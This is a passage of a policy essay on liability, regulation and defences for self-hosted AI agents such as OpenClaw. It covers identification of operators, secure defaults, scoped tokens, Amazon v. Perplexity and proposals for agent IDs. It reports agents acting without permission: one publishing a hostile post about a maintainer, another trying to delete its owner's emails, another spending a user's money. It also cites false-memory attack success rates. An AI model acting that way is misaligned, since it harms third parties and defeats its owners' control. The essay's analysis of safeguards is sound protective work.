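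The legal result could differ in each case. An operator who ordered the attack would be in much the same position as someone who had written it. If the agent had acted without instructions, a court would ask whether the operator should have foreseen something like it. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down, but also not to behave badly towards people. The operator's conduct in the six days after publication might be easier to judge, because by then the operator knew about the post and could have removed it.

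The operator had followed some common security advice by running the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, and it made the operator harder to trace. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

Identifying an anonymous operator is difficult but not always impossible. In the United States, a victim can sue an unknown person and ask the court to order a company such as GitHub to reveal account details, much as record companies identified file sharers through their internet providers. A model provider might also have payment details. But this costs money, judges often want evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous writer, and the search may turn up only a throwaway email address. If the operator had used an open-weights model at home,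 there would have been no model provider to ask.

Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's identity but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. He called for rules on operator liability and on tracing agents to their owners. Srinivasan (2026) also wants mandatory records of responsibility, because one agent can divide a job among others built by several companies. Even a victim who found the first agent's owner might not know whose agent had gone wrong.

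### Would liability make users more careful?

The owner of an agent chooses its skills, its permissions and how closely to watch it, so making owners pay for harm gives the right person a reason to be careful. Suppose isolating an agent takes an evening's work, which its owner values at $50, and reduces the chance of a $20,000 leak from 1% to 0.2%. This prevents an expected loss of $160 (0.008 × $20,000), so an owner who would always have to pay for a leak would be better off isolating the agent.

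The expected saving would fall to $40, less than the precaution costs, if victims could identify only one owner in four, or if every owner could be found but had only $5,000 to pay with. If both were true, it would fall to $10. Like file sharers, owners of agents could soon notice how rarely anyone is sued.

These calculations also hold only if owners know the risk. Someone who has never heard of malicious skills won't install a sandbox to avoid being sued over one. Liability should work better on companies, which have lawyers and money and are easy to find.

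Shruti Rajagopalan's 2026 paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of agent: those that one firm builds and runs, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those for which nobody can identify either. OpenAI's Operator agent belongs to the first group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) recounts a case in which Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and everyone knew which company had built and run it.

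Rajagopalan tested five legal doctrines, including negligence and strict liability, on all three groups. All five failed for the third group because there was nobody to hold responsible. Making the agent itself a legal person would not help, since it would have no assets and no human representative. Rajagopalan proposes borrowing from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars, which include registration and proof that someone can pay. Insurance would cover owners who have no money, but an insurer or regulator would first need a way to link an agent to its owner.

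### Should maintainers pay instead?

Maintainers are easier to find than users, and they choose the default settings. If they had to pay for leaks that a sandbox would have prevented, they would have a strong reason to turn it on by default.

But liability could cost volunteers far more than they can afford. Suppose a free agent has a million users, and each year one in 100,000 of them causes a $20,000 loss because of a bug. The maintainers would owe $200,000 a year for software that earned them nothing. Many would probably quit. The MIT licence would let others take over, but they would face the same liability, and existing copies might keep running without security fixes.

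Open-source organisations made a similar objection to the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, warning of a "chilling effect" on development (Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*). The final Act kept unpaid contributors outside its scope and created the steward category, which carries lighter duties. Nobody has measured how many volunteers would have quit under the original proposal, and most of the Act's duties have yet to begin, so its effect on open-source projects is still unknown.

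The EU's compromise puts the heavier duties on companies that make money from free software. That seems fair, and those companies can spread the cost across their customers. But if a hobbyist with no money ran the agent, the friend bears her own loss.

In many countries, when an uninsured or unidentified driver injures someone, a fund paid for by motor insurers compensates the victim. Model providers and hosting companies could pay into a similar fund for people harmed by agents. The friend could recover her money without finding out whose fault the leak was. However, the fund would give careless owners no new reason to be careful, and people running open-weights models at home would contribute nothing.

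## Would rules before release, or better defences, work better?

Liability law applies after the harm, and helps only if the victim can find someone able to pay. A government could act sooner by setting conditions that an agent must meet before its developer publishes it. Alternatively, the employers, websites and banks that deal with agents could protect themselves, whatever software their staff and customers run.

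### Which rules would have covered OpenClaw?

Most recent AI rules apply to large models or large companies, but Steinberger was a lone developer with a free program and no model of his own when he published the first version in November 2025. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a test that doesn't cover a harness because a harness needs no training.

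A US executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 29 September the White House signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

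| Rule | What brings a product under it | OpenClaw at its release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Contained no model |
| US order of June 2026 | Selection as a frontier model | Contained no model |
| White House accord | One of six companies signing it | Came from an independent developer |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial supply | Was a free hobby project |

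In November 2025, only the AI Act's duties already applied. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, but the foundation that publishes OpenClaw is a separate organisation and did not sign the accord.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks officials pay too much attention to models. In *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*, he told Hendrix (2026) that much of the governing will happen in the harness, because it breaks up tasks and calls the tools. He said a good harness can make the same model 10–20% better at programming tasks. Krikorian did not propose a specific rule for harnesses. He would probably not favour licensing them, because he wants policy to support open systems that people can run themselves.

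### Duties on the models

A law could require AI companies to test their models as agents before release, and could limit how often a model may take a harmful action under a standard set of attacks. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a limit could make a difference. Attacks using false memories succeeded in 44% of runs against Claude Opus 4.6, and in more than 80% against each of the other three models. A limit of 50% on that test would have prevented the release of those three for use in agents until their developers improved them.

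This rule would protect OpenClaw's users without regulating OpenClaw, and it would apply equally to the next popular harness. Companies would have to pay for the tests and might make their models refuse more legitimate requests. They might also train models to pass the test without making them much safer. Users could avoid the rule by running an open-weights model from a developer in another country, and no model test would stop malicious code that runs without the model reading it.

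Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, also wants to place duties on the companies that run agents. In an August interview with Brangham (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, he proposed binding best practices that change over time, including monitoring agents and checking that their sandboxes work. Those who fail to do this and cause harm would face criminal liability. A company could build these practices into its procedures, but someone running OpenClaw on an old laptop may never hear of the rules.

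### Secure defaults required by law

Governments already regulate default settings in other products. Since April 2024, British rules have banned manufacturers from setting the same easily guessed password on all their connected household devices. A similar law for agents could require a strong access token, isolation for skills written by strangers and a gateway that accepts only local connections.

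Isolation would be the most burdensome requirement, because the maintainers would have to build it into the installer or lose beginners who couldn't set it up. Volunteers would also have to spend time proving that they had complied.

Anyone could easily evade the rules by changing a setting or publishing a fork without the protection, but most people who expose a control panel do so by accident. Enforcement is the bigger problem. The British rules apply to manufacturers, importers and shops, which have business addresses and sales to lose, while a volunteer developer may have neither.

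Applying the law to companies that host agents or sell them preinstalled would be more practical, since a regulator could reach many users through a few businesses. Even then, safer defaults would not have stopped Summer Yue's agent from trying to delete emails.

### Checks by code hosts

Rules could also require GitHub and similar sites to arrange a security review once an agent becomes popular. Reviewing only popular agents would cost much less than reviewing all of them. Suppose developers publish 20,000 agents a year and each review costs $2,000. Reviewing every agent would cost $40 million. If only 50 reach 10,000 stars, reviewing those would cost $100,000.

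The drawback is that a review triggered by the threshold would start after people had copied the code. At OpenClaw's peak rate of 25,000 stars a day, a project would go from 10,000 stars to 100,000 in 3.6 days, so a two-week review could easily end after the surge. Reviewers would have found security problems in OpenClaw, since the audit in early February led to 73 security advisories. A code host could leave the project online during the review with a warning on its page, which would do less damage than taking it offline if the reviewers were wrong.

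Developers could avoid the check by splitting a project into several repositories or moving to another host. A competitor could also buy fake stars to push a project into review. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which has built its own agents on OpenClaw's technology, so an independent body would have to make the decisions. This kind of check is only an idea, and nobody knows how many flaws it would catch in time.

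### Should governments act before the harm is clear?

The best reason to act before release is that nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Serious harm might also occur before any government responds. OpenClaw already had perhaps a third of the GitHub stars it would have by late August when China's industry ministry issued its first warning, which was only advisory.

Marcus wants the US government to go much further. On Fox Business in early October, he argued that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were not enough, and warned that AI would lead to deaths (Moriarty (2026), *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Days later, after a report of incidents involving Anthropic's agents, he called for a temporary recall and compared the agents to a car with defective brakes (Marcus (2026), *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet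 access from the market*).

A government can recall a hosted product quickly. On 12 June 2026 the White House put export controls covering all foreign nationals on Mythos and on Fable, the public version of the model. The Stimson Center reports that complying was so complex that Anthropic had to withdraw both products.

Self-hosted agents, which Marcus does not discuss, would be harder to recall. Carmakers can find the owners of a faulty model through registration records, but no such record exists for OpenClaw. The government could order AI companies to refuse requests from agents, but many users could switch to open-weight models. A recall limited to company products might even push some customers towards OpenClaw.

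One objection to early rules is that regulators can't foresee the harm. In November 2025 a reviewer would have seen Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Moltbook did not exist, and nobody had yet filled ClawHub with malware. In *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, De Mooy (2026) argues that harm can come from how agents interact, even if each would pass a test on its own. She proposes that regulators monitor patterns across many systems, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

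De Mooy also cites Anthropic's legal letter to Steinberger as evidence that acting against one product fails, since the project was "renamed, not contained". The letter did leave the software unchanged, but Steinberger says Anthropic's lawyers objected to the name, so the episode shows little about what would happen if a company seriously tried to contain an agent.

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access to advanced models concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies, and diverts money from fixing vulnerable systems. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind, so restrictions delay access only briefly. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and even six months would be useful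 if defenders used them to fix flaws.

For a harness, the delay would probably be much shorter. OpenClaw combined familiar parts, and Li and colleagues found thirty similar projects within months. If a regulator had stopped Steinberger, another developer could have published something similar. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, Riley (2026) sees OpenClaw as proof that anyone can create a valuable agent without a large company behind them. A person with a weekend project would probably give up if they had to apply for a licence, though Meta could afford to apply for one for Muse.

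Some governments might accept having fewer and larger suppliers because they would be easier to regulate, but they would lose useful tools and competition. The case for checks before release is therefore stronger for a frontier model, which few companies can build, than for a harness that one programmer can write. It is stronger still for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, because publication can't be undone, as discussed earlier with the marginal-risk test.

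### What employers can block

Employers can restrict these agents without waiting for a law. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that by March 2026, agents such as OpenClaw were already changing organisations' security priorities and making it harder to distinguish a trusted colleague from an insider threat. Lin's statement that most IT departments ban such agents by default is plausible, because many companies already control what staff install. However, it is not a neutral estimate, since Lin was introducing a product meant to solve that problem.

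A company can enforce a ban by blocking installation on its own computers and scanning its network for the gateway. It can also stop unapproved programs from connecting to staff mailboxes, which is probably more effective because it works even if the agent runs on an employee's home computer.

Staff can still forward documents to a private address or paste them into an agent. They have less reason to do so if the company offers an approved agent that does the same job, much as people had less reason to pirate music once streaming was convenient. No employer has published figures on how many agents it found before and after a ban, so the effect of bans is unknown.

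### Credentials that limit the damage

The riskiest way to give an agent access to its owner's accounts is to hand over a password, which usually lets the agent do everything the owner can. Many services can instead issue a token that permits only certain actions, such as reading a calendar, and that the owner can cancel at any time.

Suppose Yue's agent had held a token that allowed it to read and label email but not delete any. When the agent lost its instruction to ask for approval, it would still have tried to delete the messages, but the mail server would have rejected the request. The limit holds even if the model loses its instructions or fails to follow them. Similarly, an agent with a prepaid card holding $50 can lose at most $50 to a scam.

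Krikorian takes this approach with his own Hermes agent. It can log his meals from photographs and look for gaps in his calendar, but it can't send email for him. He told Hendrix that people who give OpenClaw access to their bank accounts are "crazy". This is one careful engineer's setup, and it cost about $1,500 a month to run. Ordinary users may not know which permissions are dangerous, and some sites don't offer narrower permissions.

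Permissions that are sensible separately can be harmful in combination. An agent that may only read email and fill in web forms can still copy a passport scan from an email into a public page. When a service cancels a malfunctioning agent's token, the agent can still use other services, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems*. A server can certainly refuse a forbidden action, but there are no figures for how much harm narrow tokens have prevented among OpenClaw's users.

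### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites can also try to keep agents out. The main legal test involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer, but when a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this.

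Much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was about the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to each website to identify the program making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal its assistant, which made the assistant harder for Amazon to block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

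Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

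Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that federal law punishes the person who enters a computer without permission. The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did. The assistant was only a tool, so the user was the one who had entered. Amazon's interpretation of the law might also have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. The court found little evidence that the assistant was driving Amazon's customers away.

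The court limited its decision to the facts before it. It left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering a website, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another request by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

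Amazon then relied on its terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent could not see passwords. The next day, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law.

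Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, OpenClaw's maintainers would be even harder to blame for entering a website, because they don't send instructions to anyone's copy. Amazon would have to act against individual customers. It could close their accounts, which might deter regular shoppers, but it would first have to detect the agents.

The Muse block shows that a website can recognise at least some agents that don't identify themselves. A copy of OpenClaw that controls an ordinary browser from a home connection is probably harder to spot. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, as unreliable. It suggests watching for visitors who act faster than people can, but an agent can avoid detection this way by slowing down.

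A website may also have commercial reasons to block agents. Amazon has its own AI agents, and Perplexity accused it of suppressing a competitor that undermined its advertising. Agents that shop for customers may ignore the products Amazon wants to promote. Amazon's block could therefore protect its income as well as its customers. There are no public figures on how many unwanted purchases or thefts the block prevented.

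### How an agent identifier would work

If agents identified themselves, websites wouldn't have to guess. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose an ID for each running copy of an AI system, rather than one for the whole product. Suppose an agent with such an ID wants to book a restaurant table online:

1. An issuer, such as the company that runs the agent for its user, creates a unique string. One part identifies the system and the other identifies this copy.
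2. The issuer adds useful information, such as a description of the system, its past incidents and the ID of any agent that created it.
3. The issuer signs the ID digitally, so that others can detect a forgery.
4. The agent sends the ID with its booking request.
5. The restaurant's website checks the signature, and also checks that the ID belongs to this agent and not to one that copied it.
6. The website accepts the booking, slows the agent down, asks for a human or refuses.
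7. If the agent makes 200 false bookings, the website reports the ID. The issuer can stop the agent and tell its owner, and other websites can refuse it.

The fifth step matters because a genuine ID is useless if any agent can copy it. One solution is for the agent to sign each request with a secret key. An ID can also help investigators when one agent creates others. In an example from Chan, Kolt and colleagues, a scammer's agent starts several other agents through different companies, and each makes fraudulent phone calls. Links between the IDs would lead investigators back to the original agent.

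*Visibility into AI Agents (2024)* suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent's user, developer and deployer. Chan, Wei and colleagues later proposed that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal case. With such a system, Scott Shambaugh could have asked a court for the name of MJ Rathbun's owner instead of searching for clues.

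Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited trials of agent IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They think services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits. Both papers propose designs, and neither tested whether IDs reduce fraud or accidents.

### Why a hobbyist might not use one

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no company to issue the agent an ID. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest an automatic service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for secure connections, but they leave the details for later work. Unless the service checked who was asking, an owner whose agent had been blocked could request a new ID. Such checks would require owners to trust the service with personal information.

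Identifying itself can also put an agent at a disadvantage. If six out of ten websites accept agents that identify themselves, but nine accept an agent posing as a person, a hobbyist would do better without the ID. Websites could change that by giving identified agents faster service and fewer CAPTCHAs, or by slowing visitors they suspect of being undeclared agents.

A separate entrance for agents, which Chan, Wei and colleagues call an agent channel, could help. They note that a service could close it during an attack without shutting out human visitors. Krikorian sees similar possibilities in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to request information and use tools. A newspaper could use it to let a subscriber's agent read articles while setting its own permissions and prices.

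Privacy is another reason to refuse an ID. Websites could compare records and follow an ID from one site to another, as advertisers do with cookies. An attacker who learned which sites an agent visited could plant malicious instructions there. Because OpenClaw's code is open, a user worried about this could remove the part that sends the ID. A fraudster could do the same, or use someone else's ID.

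Secure web connections show that a voluntary standard can spread. They became normal partly because browsers warned people about insecure sites and Let's Encrypt made certificates free. But agent owners may have less reason to adopt a standard than shops did, because a shop wants customers to know its website is genuine, while an agent's owner may prefer that nobody notices the agent.

### Who would vouch for an agent?

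An identifier shows which agent is visiting, but not whether it is safe. Riley argues that filters will never catch every harmful agent or skill, so the industry should keep lists of software that people can trust. Riley cites findings that 12–20% of skills on ClawHub and similar catalogues were malicious. That fits the earliest counts but is far above the 1% that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious on ClawHub in April. Riley has an interest in such lists as head of the Data Transfer Initiative, which operates its own registry of trusted services.

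Certification has failed before. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A trusted list of agents would need independent checks of the people who run it.

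*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why this is harder on the open internet than inside a company. A company can set rules for all its agents, and a group of companies can agree on shared rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and the report identifies a gap in standards for agent identity.

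The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 that includes work on security and identity. Its standards are generally voluntary, but government agencies and large companies could require them in contracts. Hobbyists would be more likely to adopt a standard if OpenClaw included it by default and popular websites accepted it. De Mooy argues that NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks focuses on individual organisations and so leaves out harm that arises when many people's agents interact.

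### Making harm harder, whatever the software

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that controlling who has a technology becomes less practical as more people learn to build it. Alongside such controls, it recommends reducing how much harm a given amount of use causes. Its framework covers ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage.

In the earlier example of the leaked passport scan, the friend could have avoided the problem by not emailing the scan. The lender could have defended against the fraud by asking for more than a picture of a passport. If the fraud had succeeded anyway, a quick way to cancel the loan and correct her credit record would have remedied much of the damage.

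Some remedies work even if only one service adopts them. Chan, Wei and colleagues say this of systems that let people intervene in an agent's work or undo its actions, whereas an identifier is useful only if others recognise it. A mail service that keeps deleted messages for 30 days protects its own customers immediately. When an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, a gym able to restore the list could have put that person back. Neither measure would help after a privacy leak, because a service can't take back a passport number that a fraudster has already seen.

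Adaptation also costs money, often for people who never chose to use an agent. A lender might still find it worthwhile. Suppose one loan application in 5,000 uses a stolen passport scan and costs the lender $20,000. An extra identity check that stops half of these frauds would save an average of $2 per application, so it would pay for itself at $1 per application. The check would work just as well if the scan came from a hacked hotel or a stolen laptop rather than an agent.
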